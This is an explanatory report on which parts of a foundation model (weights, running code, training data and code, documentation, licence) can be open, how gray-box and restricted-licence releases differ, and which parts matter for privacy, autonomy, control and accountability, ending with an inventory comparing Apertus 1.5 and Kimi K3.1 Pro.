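# Open-weight, restricted-licence and gray-box foundation models: which kinds of openness matter for privacy, autonomy and control

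## The parts of a model that can be open, and two meanings of "gray-box"

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that other people then adapt to many jobs, such as drafting letters, writing code or summarising medical notes. Some developers only let customers exchange messages with the model. Others publish it for anyone to download, sometimes with conditions, and a few also publish the data and programs they used to make it. People call most of these arrangements "open", but the word is too broad for choosing a model. A clinic that wants to keep its records in the building needs different parts to be open than a journalist who wants to know what a model learned from.

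### From training data to a running model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They collect text, images and other examples from the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they feed these examples to a neural network, a set of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths a little. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples or rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

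The connection strengths are the model's weights. After training, they are numbers stored in a set of files. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill about 2.8 terabytes. To use a model, someone loads the weights onto suitable chips and runs a program that turns a prompt into a calculation and the result back into text. Running this program doesn't require the training data or the training code, so a developer can publish the weights and withhold the rest.

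That leaves six parts that a developer can release or withhold separately. The G7 (2026), whose digital ministers published a glossary of AI openness in May, define most of them in much this way:

- Training data: the text, images and other examples that the model learned from.
- Training code: the programs that filtered the data and ran the training, with their settings and the specification of the network's architecture.
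- Weights: the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Whoever holds them can run the model.
- Running code ("deployment code" in the glossary): the program that loads the weights and produces answers.
- Documentation: the developer's written account of the model, including where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.
- Licence: the legal text that fixes who may use the published parts, and for what.

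The licence differs from the other five parts because it is a permission attached to them. Descriptions of BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, show how easily people confuse access with permission. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists BLOOM with Pythia and OLMo as fully open-source, on the grounds that every element of the training pipeline is public. Bengio and colleagues put it one step below "fully open" on their scale because its licence restricts use. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is about what people can obtain and the second is about what they may do with it.

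Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish these by asking who can have each asset and for what purposes. They add that the answers can change over time, for example when a developer widens access in steps or withdraws an old model.

Even a complete set of weights is only part of a product like ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Someone who downloads a model's weights has to supply whatever else the job needs.

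### Four goals

Privacy here means keeping the user's prompts, documents and fine-tuning data from other parties. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on the user's own data.) For example, a clinic might want a model to summarise patients' letters without any letter leaving the clinic's own computers.

Autonomy is the user's freedom to adapt a model, keep running it and move it without anyone's permission. Suppose a schoolbook publisher spends a year tuning a model to translate into a minority language. If the model's owner can switch it off, the publisher lacks autonomy, however good the translations are. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of closed models regularly retire them.

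Control is the power to set, monitor, correct or revoke how people use a model. It may be split between the organisation using the model, the company hosting it and the developer that trained it. If a bank finds that its chat assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee, whether it can correct the error the same afternoon depends on how much of this power it holds. Publishing the weights moves power away from the developer, who can no longer recall the copies and by default does not see what people do with them. The bank may welcome that, but a developer trying to stop a fraudster from using the same model will not.

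Accountability means outsiders can check how a model was made and why it behaves as it does, and can hold someone answerable. A rejected job applicant might ask whether the model that ranked the applications learned a prejudice from its training data. An investigator would have to compare biases in the data with biases in the model, which, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, requires access to the data.

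### Four types of model, by what a user can reach

In *Position*, Agrawal, Mertel and Mayer (2025) sort models into open-source, open-weight, gray-box and black-box. They write about federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model. Each organisation trains it on its own private records and passes on only the changes to the model. This focus makes them unusually strict about what leaves a user's premises, but their classification is useful well outside federated learning.

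With an open-source model, the user has the weights, the architecture and the training code. The training data should at least be clearly documented and ideally be open too, and the licence should let users distribute the models they make by training it further.

With an open-weight model, the user has the weights and enough code to run them, while the developer keeps the training data. The user can still apply any fine-tuning method, because all of them work on the weights. Agrawal and colleagues treat licensing as a separate question and contrast the licences of Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral-7B. Their "open-weight" category therefore includes models with restrictive licences, which the G7 would call "Weights Available AI".

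A gray-box model, in their scheme, is usually a downloadable model that a provider hosts on its own servers. Users access some of the model's internals through an interface, most often to train an adapter, which is a small set of extra numbers added to a frozen model. In the common LoRA design, a large matrix of weights W stays fixed, and the model calculates with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 wide, fine-tuning changes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or under one per cent. In a gray-box arrangement, W sits on the provider's machines, and B and A normally do too during training.

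The word "usually" matters in that definition because a provider can also offer this kind of access to a model that outsiders cannot download. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model that customers could fine-tune through an interface without having its weights. Other providers don't allow tuning but do expose token probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each fragment of text is to come next.

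Users of a black-box model can only send inputs and receive outputs, but they can still adapt it a little from the outside. In Fed-BBPT, a method Agrawal and colleagues describe, each participant trains its own small model, a prompt generator, to write better prompts for the large one. The participant sends each generated prompt to the large model with some local data and uses the answer to score the prompt. Ordinary training would use the large model's weights to calculate which way to adjust each number in the generator. The participant does not have those weights, so the method estimates the direction from the scores alone. Agrawal and colleagues also note that users of a hosted model cannot be sure which system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) was in place, so they may not know what they are tuning against.

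They also rate how far a user controls each component of a tuned model, and so can protect it against tampering:

| Component | Open-source | Open-weight | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Adapters | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Prompt generator | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first two columns are identical, so for someone who only wants to tune and run a model, the main difference is whether they have the weights.

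The gray-box type has grown since these authors began writing. Together AI, a hosting company they use as their example, now sells both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Qwen, GLM and Kimi models. Its announcement, *Together Post-Training*, says that customers write the training loop themselves. Tinker works in a similar way. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer's program steers the training through four functions, which generate text from the model, calculate gradients (the direction in which each trainable number should change), apply those changes, and save the state of the training. The customer chooses the examples, the measure of error and the rewards, while Thinking Machines Lab runs the chips and stores the saved versions. The customer has a good deal of freedom for a gray-box service, but does not possess the machine on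 which the model runs.

### The same word for a different limit

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues used "gray-box" more loosely, for anything between a black box and a completely open model. It measured openness by weights, architecture and code, licence, and data, so a model that anyone could download under a restrictive licence also counted as gray. This grouped together different kinds of restriction. The same version found that reaching a model through a provider's interface puts a user's private data at risk, but that a restrictive licence does not.

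OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that lets users do almost anything with the model. But a company that tunes a gpt-oss model on Tinker works through Tinker's four functions, and none of them lets it inspect the base model or run it on its own machines. The restriction comes from the access Tinker provides, not from the licence.

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is the reverse. Anyone can download, study and change all its weights, but Moonshot AI's licence restricts some commercial use. A company needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it sells others access to run or fine-tune models and its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months.

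The two limits differ in whether a user can ignore them. The Tinker customer cannot, because the service has no command for what it wants. The hosting company with K3 on its servers can start selling access immediately, because nothing in the files prevents it, and Moonshot's remedy is legal action. Kapoor and colleagues make the general point that restrictions on the use of published weights are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. The licence still binds a law-abiding business, which has to check both limits because one may apply even when the other does not.

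"Gray-box" is best kept for limits on how much of a model users can access. A downloadable model with limits on who may use it, where or for what is a restricted-licence model. Few sources use labels this precisely. Willison (2026), a developer who writes a widely read blog on language models, credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source", but K3 doesn't qualify as "open weight" under the G7's typology either, because that label requires an open source licence. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a public ranking of chatbots, uses both labels more loosely than the G7. It classifies models under the Llama, Gemma and non-commercial licences as "Open Weights", and models under Apache 2.0 or MIT as "Open Source", whether or not their training data is public.

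Setting access against licence gives a grid, here with four current models and services in it:

| | Open source licence | Restricted licence |
|---|---|---|
| User downloads and runs the weights | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
| Provider hosts the model, user tunes part of it (gray-box) | gpt-oss on Tinker | Llama 4 Maverick on Together AI |

People overlook the bottom right-hand cell. Together AI lists Llama 4 Maverick among the models customers can fine-tune, under the heading "open-source", although Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models have restrictive licence conditions and come without training code. A customer there is subject to both limits and to Together AI's own terms of service.

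The grid classifies arrangements, so the same model can appear in more than one cell, as gpt-oss does above. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced another such model, Inkling, which anyone can download in full and customers can also tune on the company's servers. A model can also move between cells. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that when the model appeared on 23 October 2026, customers could use it only through Moonshot's own services, with the weights promised by 4 November. By 5 November the weights were on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A clinic that had ruled the model out in October because it couldn't download the weights then had reason to reconsider, starting with the licence.

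Black-box access would make a third row. Kimi K3 belongs in that row as well as the top one, because within days of its release seven providers were selling black-box access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Their users can move up the grid by downloading the weights and finding the hardware to run them, which is a serious expense for a model of this size. Moving from the right-hand column to the left takes an agreement with the developer or a different model, whatever hardware the user has. A customer of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can make neither move, because Anthropic has not published the weights or a licence to them.

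## Working out which parts must be open for which goal

Whether a model is open enough depends on the user's goal. Most cases can be settled by naming the goal, supposing that the developer has withheld one part, and asking what the user can no longer do or verify. If the user can no longer reach the goal, the part is necessary. If the user can still reach it with more work or more trust, the part is helpful. If nothing changes, the part is irrelevant to that goal, though it may matter for another.

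A clinic that wants to summarise patients' letters without any letter leaving the building needs only the model's weights and the code to run them. Without the weights, it would have to send the letters to a company that has them. It does not need the training data, because the model can run on the clinic's own computers without it. A licence that forbids reselling the model would not affect where the letters go.

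The goal has to be specific, because "privacy" might also mean the privacy of people whose medical records ended up in the training data, and publishing that data would harm them. Who needs the part also matters. The clinic must hold the weights itself, but someone investigating a biased model may only need to see the training data under supervision. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) discusses arrangements in which selected researchers or auditors get deeper access than the public.

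### A table for federated learning

*Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open Models* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2025) is a two-author version of the position paper with the four model types. It applies much the same test to organisations that train a model jointly through federated learning. Agrawal and Mayer assess how badly the lack of each part would damage three principles. Privacy means participants keep their training data to themselves. Autonomy means they decide what to train on and how to contribute, and commonly own the result. Heterogeneity means participants with very different data can all take part.

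| Part that is not open | Harm to privacy | Harm to autonomy | Harm to heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | severe | severe | limited or indirect |
| Licence | none | severe | limited or indirect |
| Training data | none | none | none |

Without the weights, participants must use a provider's interface. The provider receives their text, which harms privacy, and decides which kinds of tuning to offer, which harms autonomy. Participants can still train on varied data, so heterogeneity is harmed only indirectly, when the provider's policies or data protection law exclude some participants. Agrawal and Mayer put code in the same row as weights because weights are hard or impossible to use without the architecture and the code.

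A model under a restrictive licence still runs on the participants' own machines, so their data stays private, but they lose the freedom to decide how to use the tuned model afterwards. Under the Llama 3 licence, for example, a company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. Fees or international sanctions may also keep some participants from obtaining a model at all, which would indirectly harm heterogeneity.

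The bottom row is empty because tuning starts from the finished weights, so participants can train further on their own records without knowing what data the developer used. Agrawal and Mayer concede that information about the original data may be useful, but they don't think federated learning makes it more useful.

### Which cells survive elsewhere

Most people choosing a model have no partners to train with, so the heterogeneity column doesn't apply to them. The other six cells are fairly sound.

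Closed weights harm the privacy of prompts as much as that of tuning data, because a hosted model has to receive both. In federated learning, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct private examples from the updates that participants share, so Agrawal and Mayer call open models necessary but not sufficient for privacy. The case for holding the weights is slightly simpler for an organisation that trains alone, because it sends no updates, though it still has to secure its own machines.

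Closed weights also harm autonomy outside federated learning, and the harm grows over time. Solaiman and colleagues note that a provider can change a hosted model without notice, whereas a local copy stays the same for as long as its owner keeps it.

A restrictive licence does no harm to privacy for anyone it allows to run the model. But if it excludes a user altogether, perhaps because of their country, a law-abiding user may have to use a hosted service and send their data there.

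How much a licence harms a user's autonomy depends on the clause and on what the user plans to do, so "severe" describes the worst case. Llama's 700-million-user clause affects a handful of companies. But Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that Meta also attaches an acceptable use policy to Llama, and a list of forbidden uses can restrict even a two-person firm.

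People who run models themselves disagree most about whether autonomy requires the training data. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studies r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for such users. Some members insisted that an open source model must come with its data and training code, because otherwise nobody can build it from scratch. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless" and valued the weights far more, since others can use them for their own purposes. The two views concern different goals. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), people need the weights to repurpose a model, and the training data and code to reproduce it.

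If autonomy means being able to adapt a model, keep it running and move it elsewhere, then open weights provide nearly all of it. Open training data helps a little. For example, a schoolbook publisher that knows how much text in its minority language the model was trained on can estimate how much fine-tuning the model will need.

### Adding accountability and control

The bottom row does not hold when the goal is accountability. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. Investigators would want the training data, to see whether it included enough night scenes and enough people like her. Without that data, nobody outside the company could tell whether the model could have learned to recognise her. Investigators would also want the weights, to examine how the system weighted its inputs, and the logs, which might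 show whether it failed to detect her, misclassified her as a shadow or braked too late.

Releases differ widely in how much they disclose about training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, which describes the training data as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". An investigator can do very little with that description. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of models, identifies every training dataset and the version used, and all of the datasets are public.

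*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that outsiders need the post-training methods as well as the data before they can verify a developer's safety claims. The logs are created only when someone runs the model, so no release of weights and data can include them. Open data makes a fault easier to explain, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone accountable for it. Nobel and colleagues observe that if a developer trains on public datasets and the model discriminates, it becomes hard to say who is to blame.

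Control doesn't fit the table, because Agrawal and Mayer count only the harm from withholding a part, and publishing the weights also takes power away from the developer. Nobel and colleagues argue that open weights also weaken society's power to set and enforce rules, while empowering individual users.

The licence restores little of that power. *Beyond the Binary* reports allegations that models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licences prohibited it, and concludes that access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governance than legal restrictions. This conclusion applies more to determined wrongdoers than to law-abiding businesses.

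So a column for control has to specify whose control it covers. If a bank's chat assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee, the bank can put the correct fee in the assistant's instructions, filter its answers and log its conversations, even with a hosted model. Holding the weights also lets the bank make deeper corrections and stops a provider from changing the model it relies on. Open weights are therefore helpful to the bank but not strictly necessary, whereas a developer that wants to be able to cut off a fraudster's access almost has to keep the weights closed.

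### Two problems with the labels

Agrawal and Mayer's table of parts is more reliable than their types of model. They give open-source models a free licence and open-weight models a restrictive one, as if the licence followed from the type. The three-author version kept licensing separate. But gpt-oss-120b has an Apache 2.0 licence, and Nobel and colleagues describe DeepSeek R1, another downloadable model, as having freely licensed weights and closed training data. Neither model fits either type. Someone relying on the types would conclude that choosing an open-weight model reduces autonomy, when the loss comes from particular licences.

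Their example of an open-source model, Mistral-7B, is also wrong, because their own definition requires access to the training data. They list it because of its Apache 2.0 licence, but Nobel and colleagues report that Mistral withheld the datasets, and even information about them, because of competition. Mistral-7B is an open-weight model in the G7's terms. Apertus 1.5 would have been a better example, because its weights and training code are under Apache 2.0 and its data is available.

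The mistake is harmless for federated learning, because the training data row is empty for that goal. If accountability is also a goal, the mistake leads an investigator to a model whose training data nobody outside Mistral can examine.

### Other ways to divide the question

Solaiman and colleagues argue for considering access as well as release, because people may be unable to use a part that a developer has made available. They look at three kinds of access: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, interfaces and licences) and utility (such as the languages a model handles and the quality of its documentation). They illustrate resourcing with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Running it takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips for a compressed version, or twelve for full precision with the longest inputs. At early 2025 prices, the chips alone cost about 200,000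 or 300,000 dollars, so a clinic that can't afford them gains no privacy from this model's open weights.

Agrawal and Mayer are less concerned about hardware. They cite experiments in which researchers tuned compressed models with LoRA adapters on a single chip, using about 5 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters and under 48 gigabytes for one with 65 billion. The two accounts are compatible because they concern models of very different sizes. Both show that a part can be necessary for a goal but not sufficient, so anyone who finds that a goal requires the weights should then work out what the hardware would cost.

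The access approach is less useful for comparing models. Solaiman and colleagues compare four models, two downloadable and two closed, and enter "yes" for the ability to fine-tune and "customized" for the licence of all four. These entries hide the difference between tuning one's own copy and tuning through a provider's interface. The approach also treats the licence as a matter of usability, which groups legal permission with chat window design, although better engineering can improve only the design.

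Nobel and colleagues, two law professors and an electrical engineer, divide AI into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Control is hard to achieve through openness partly because system prompts, filters, logs and applications belong to a running service. Whoever runs the service holds them, whatever the developer has published.

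The published article assesses the components by their effects on safety, innovation, democratic control and national security. It discusses audits mainly under safety and public scrutiny under democratic control. An earlier draft, *Unbundling AI Openness*, listed six components and treated accountability as a separate goal. The draft's arrangement is more useful for someone choosing a model, because a model can be safe enough for a job and still be impossible to investigate when something goes wrong.

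Nobel and colleagues disagree with Agrawal and Mayer about whether openness should be the default. Agrawal and Mayer would start with an open model and accept a closed one only if they had to. Nobel and colleagues deny that openness is good in itself, because opening a component may serve one goal and damage another. Part of the difference comes from their audiences. A group of hospitals choosing a model can reasonably put its own privacy first, while a legislator also has to consider what everyone else will do with the same weights.

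Nobel and colleagues also reveal a weakness in the withholding test, which removes one part at a time even though the parts depend on each other. An open source application built on a closed, hosted model inherits that model's limits, and publishing the training code achieves much less while the data stays secret. The test is therefore worth repeating on the actual combination of parts in a release.

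The third alternative came out of a 2024 meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University organised for more than 40 researchers and practitioners. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) separates components (datasets, code and weights) from attributes (documentation, licences and safeguards). Each component can have its own attributes, so the weights may have one licence, the code another and the data several more. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) likewise concludes that no single licence check can capture openness.

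This is more accurate than Agrawal and Mayer's single row for "licence", and anyone using such a row should say which licence they mean. But Basdevant and colleagues set out to describe openness and deliberately gave no list of requirements. They list benefits of opening each component and leave the question of which components matter for which use to later work.

### Five parts and four goals

The matrix below applies the withholding test to that question. It treats the weights and the code that runs them as one part, as Agrawal and Mayer do. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its architecture, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into fragments) and enough code to run it. "Licence" means an open source licence on the weights, and "control" means control by the organisation using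 the model. For control by the developer, the entry for weights would be reversed.

Privacy depends on only one row of the table, while accountability needs almost all of them. No part is strictly necessary for control, because so much control comes from running the service. These entries still need to be tested against evidence, and some are less certain than others. The entry for training code and accountability is open to dispute, since few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run even if they had the code.

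| Part | Privacy | Autonomy | Control | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and running code | **Necessary**: otherwise a provider receives the data | **Necessary**: otherwise a provider can change or retire the model | **Helpful**: allows deeper corrections than instructions and filters | **Necessary**: outsiders can test answers without them, but not trace the causes |
| Licence | **Irrelevant**, provided that it lets the user run the model | **Necessary**: other terms may require permission for the planned use | **Helpful**: leaves the choice of uses to the organisation | **Helpful**: lets investigators share modified copies |
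| Training data | **Irrelevant**: does not affect where prompts go | **Helpful**: tuning works without it, rebuilding does not | **Helpful**: can show where a fault came from | **Necessary**: shows what the model had a chance to learn |
| Training code | **Irrelevant**: the finished model runs without it | **Helpful**: needed to rebuild the model, not to tune it | **Irrelevant**: users correct the finished model by other means | **Necessary**: otherwise outsiders take the developer's word for the method |
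| Documentation | **Irrelevant**: a description does not keep data in the building | **Helpful**: saves work in adapting the model | **Helpful**: warns of weaknesses to guard against | **Necessary**: raw files rarely show where data came from or how people labelled it |

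## Checking what a release contains

The matrix only helps someone who knows which components of a model the developer has published. Announcements are a poor guide, because developers, journalists and governments call almost any downloadable model "open". The G7 asks them to state at least which components are available and whether restrictions apply, but its document is non-binding. For now, users have to list the components and restrictions themselves.

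### Taking the inventory

Most downloadable models have a Hugging Face page with a licence field, a list of files and a model card, which is the developer's description of the model. To check a release, a reader can start with that page, then read the documents it links to, and finally look for anything relevant that it doesn't link to.

1. Write down the exact name and version of the model, the account that published it, and any earlier model that the developer built it from. An earlier model can bring its own conditions. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, come under both the MIT licence and the terms of the base models that DeepSeek started from, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out.
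2. Read the licence field, then open the licence file. If the field says "other", or has a name that only this developer uses, someone has to read the whole text. Note which parts the file covers, since code and weights often have different licences.
3. Look through the files. Check whether the weights are complete, whether anyone can download them or only people who accept some terms first, and whether the running code is there too. The size gives a rough test. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at about half a byte each, so its weights should fill at least 1.4 terabytes, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports 1.56 terabytes.
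4. Search the model card and the technical report for the training data. Names of datasets, versions and filtering rules count as disclosure. A phrase such as "publicly available sources" doesn't.
5. Open every link to code or data. Some links lead to a few example scripts for fine-tuning, when a reader might expect the programs that trained the model.
6. Search the developer's own website for usage policies. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the model cards or the licences.

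The entry for each part should record whether the developer published it fully, partly or not at all, and on what terms. It should also give the page and date it relies on, because repositories change after release. For example, the changelog in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) shows that the company removed a default system prompt and corrected an error in the chat template. "Not found" is safer than "withheld" until someone has searched the technical report as well as the model card.

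### Four yardsticks

Four public rating schemes turn an inventory of a release's contents into a class or a score, and they can give conflicting results for the same model.

The G7's typology of 29 May 2026 is the simplest. Every tier requires the developer to release the model free of charge.

| G7 tier | Weights and running code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | required | required | all of it | open source |
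| Open Source AI | required | required | all that the developer can share | open source |
| Open Weights AI | required | not required | not required | open source |
| Weights Available AI | required | not required | not required | restricted |

In the second tier, a developer may withhold data only if sharing it is legally or technically impossible. It must then document all the data in detail and say where others can get any that is public or for sale. A company that keeps its data secret from competitors, as Mistral did, does not qualify.

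The tiers are useful for quickly checking whether you may reuse a model, because the bottom two differ only in the licence. They are less useful for judging transparency, because one licence restriction puts a model in the lowest tier no matter how much else the developer has published.

Under the Open Source AI Definition, a system either qualifies as open source or does not. The definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, and is based on the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. According to the Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), a developer must release the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how it built the data to meet the definition.

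That last alternative is disputed. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a commentary from a software analyst firm, describes two camps. Purists object, as some r/LocalLLaMA members do, that nobody can rebuild a model without its data. Pragmatists reply that dataset licensing is complicated and that many datasets are too large to distribute. RedMonk finds both positions legitimate and doubts that one definition could satisfy both. The G7 avoided the choice by giving each camp a tier, although its second tier is stricter than RedMonk's summary, which says the data "may or may not" be included.

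The definition is also hardest to apply where people disagree about it. The Open Source Initiative publishes a checklist of required parts, but if a developer withholds the datasets, reviewers have to "extrapolate" from the research paper, the technical report and the data card (a summary of a dataset). The checklist includes a warning that it is not an operating manual for evaluating models. The definition is therefore useful for rejecting a claim of "open source" when the training code is missing or the licence is restrictive, but much less useful for confirming one when the data is described but not published.

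For a detailed list of parts, the best source is LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from a branch of the Linux Foundation. It divides a release into 17 components and three classes, each of which includes the one before:

- Class III, Open Model: the architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card and data card, with sample outputs optional. This is enough to fine-tune a model and build a product on it.
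- Class II, Open Tooling Model: also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data, and supporting libraries and tools. With these, outsiders can study the training process and check benchmark claims.
- Class I, Open Science Model: also a research paper, the datasets, the code that prepared them and weights saved at intermediate stages, with metadata optional. Outsiders can then audit the whole process or reproduce a similar model.

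Two of its rules can surprise people who know the G7 tiers. Running code is compulsory only from Class II, while the G7 requires it in every tier. Class I datasets may have any licence or none, so users may not have the right to reuse a Class I model's data. Every class does require a data card and an open licence for the weights. A model with undisclosed training data therefore gets no class, even if anyone can download and run it.

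The European Open Source AI Index uses 14 dimensions in three areas, which Dingemanse (2024) explains by comparing two models that their developers called open source. Availability covers the code, the data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights of the instruction-tuned version. Documentation covers the code, the architecture, preprints, peer-reviewed papers, the model card and the data sheet. Access covers ways of running the model locally, interfaces and the licence.

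Dingemanse compares BloomZ, a tuned version of BLOOM, with Llama 3.1. The BigScience project published BloomZ's training code, described its data in detail and identified the collection of prompts used for tuning. Meta published no code for Llama except scripts for running it, and described the base model's data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Dingemanse concludes that BloomZ can justifiably be called open source and that Llama is "at best open weights".

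The G7's tiers would class BloomZ as Weights Available AI, like Llama, because BloomZ's weights have a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses. An investigator who relied on the tier would miss the large difference in what the two developers disclosed, and a company that relied on Dingemanse's verdict might miss the restrictions on use. The index is more useful for assessing accountability, while the G7's typology is more useful for finding out what a licence permits. The index can lag behind releases. On 27 August 2026, it covered Kimi K2.5 and a version of Apertus from September 2025, both of which have successors.

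### What developers usually publish

RedMonk applied the G7's tiers to the licences of 68 models it had surveyed in May 2026. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI and 20 as Weights Available AI. None qualified for either of the open source tiers.

IBM, Meta and DeepSeek came closer than the other developers to releasing a full training pipeline. IBM published detailed documentation of its training but not the code. Meta released recipes and scripts for fine-tuning Llama. DeepSeek came closest, releasing code for reinforcement learning and scripts for distillation, but not the rest of the pipeline.

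RedMonk left out OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Both come with data, code and weights, but RedMonk didn't consider them competitive with the models in its sample. The zero therefore applies to the models that a business would probably shortlist for performance. An organisation that needs accountability should start with the ones RedMonk excluded.

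RedMonk expects "open weights" to become the usual term by default, at least until truly open source models are more competitive. The developers of Apertus agree that fully open models trail in capability, but the gap varies with the task. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller Apertus model followed instructions better than every model it was compared with, including models with only open weights.

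Chae and colleagues chose models by popularity instead of performance. They took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and recorded which had a model card, a licence and an acceptable use policy. They also searched the cards for safety keywords based on a list of risks from NIST, the American standards agency. They call all these models "open-weight", including those under restrictive licences such as Llama's.

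Of the models, 99.6 per cent had a card of some kind, 75.2 per cent had fields specifically about safety, and 85.0 per cent had an explicit licence. That leaves 75 very popular models without an explicit licence. Their inventory entry is "no permission found", because a missing licence does not grant permission.

Only 21.2 per cent of the sampled models had an acceptable use policy. This excludes Qwen models, whose policy is on Alibaba's website but not in their model cards. They make up 19.2 per cent of the sample, so including them would raise the share to about 40 per cent. The lower figure is the right one for what a user would learn from the download page, but the inventory has to go beyond that page to find policies like Qwen's.

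Download numbers explained less than one per cent of the variation in how many safety-related keywords a model's card contained. The developer's identity was far more informative. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards from Qwen contained few. When Chae and colleagues mapped the cards by similarity of text, cards from the same developer tended to cluster. They attribute this to companies writing cards according to their own conventions and internal rules, with little influence from user demand.

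All 500 models were already popular, so the study can't show whether obscure models have worse documentation. Counting keywords also gives a card credit for mentioning a danger, even if the developer never tested for it. Chae and colleagues criticise cards that say a model "may generate harmful content" without describing what was tested. Still, for someone drawing up a shortlist, a developer's previous model cards are a better guide to documentation quality than download counts.

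### Apertus 1.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro side by side

Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. Its 1.5 release and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared within weeks of each other, and both are on Hugging Face. An inventory of the two looks like this:

| Part | Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Complete: two final models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and versions from earlier stages | Complete: one final model with 2.8 trillion parameters |
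| Running code | Complete: model cards list the supported programs | Complete: custom code in the repository |
| Training code | Complete, under permissive licences | Partial: some infrastructure code for its predecessor, K3 |
| Training data | Complete: a public list with versions and licences | Not found: K3's card gives neither size nor collection method |
| Documentation | Technical report, model cards and a charter of values | Announcement, model card and K3's technical report |
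| Licence on the weights | Apache 2.0, but users must accept a use policy to download | Custom, named "kimi-k3.1-pro" |

The Apertus column takes the longest to fill in because the release contains so much. Xu and colleagues list 14 code repositories covering the training programs, tokenizer, data preparation and evaluations. They also published the fine-tuning examples and the pairs of answers used to teach the models preferences. The charter, which sets out the principles behind the models' behaviour, does not clearly fit any of the four yardsticks.

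Apertus 1.5 is also built on an earlier model. The team trained version 1.0 on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), then continued training with about 4 trillion more for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Someone investigating what the model learned has to go back to the 1.0 release, which included the data pipelines, the training code and intermediate checkpoints.

On this evidence Apertus 1.5 belongs in the G7's top tier, but nobody can download the final models without accepting an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the broad grant of rights in Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such restrictions. The inventory should record both the licence and the policy, and flag the conflict for whoever reads the licence. Dingemanse counts a consent form against Llama's weights, so a consistent grader would have to count this requirement against Apertus's weights too.

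Class I of the Model Openness Framework also requires log files from training and the optimizer states, which are running values that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. The release list in the technical report includes neither, so someone would have to check the repositories for them before awarding the class.

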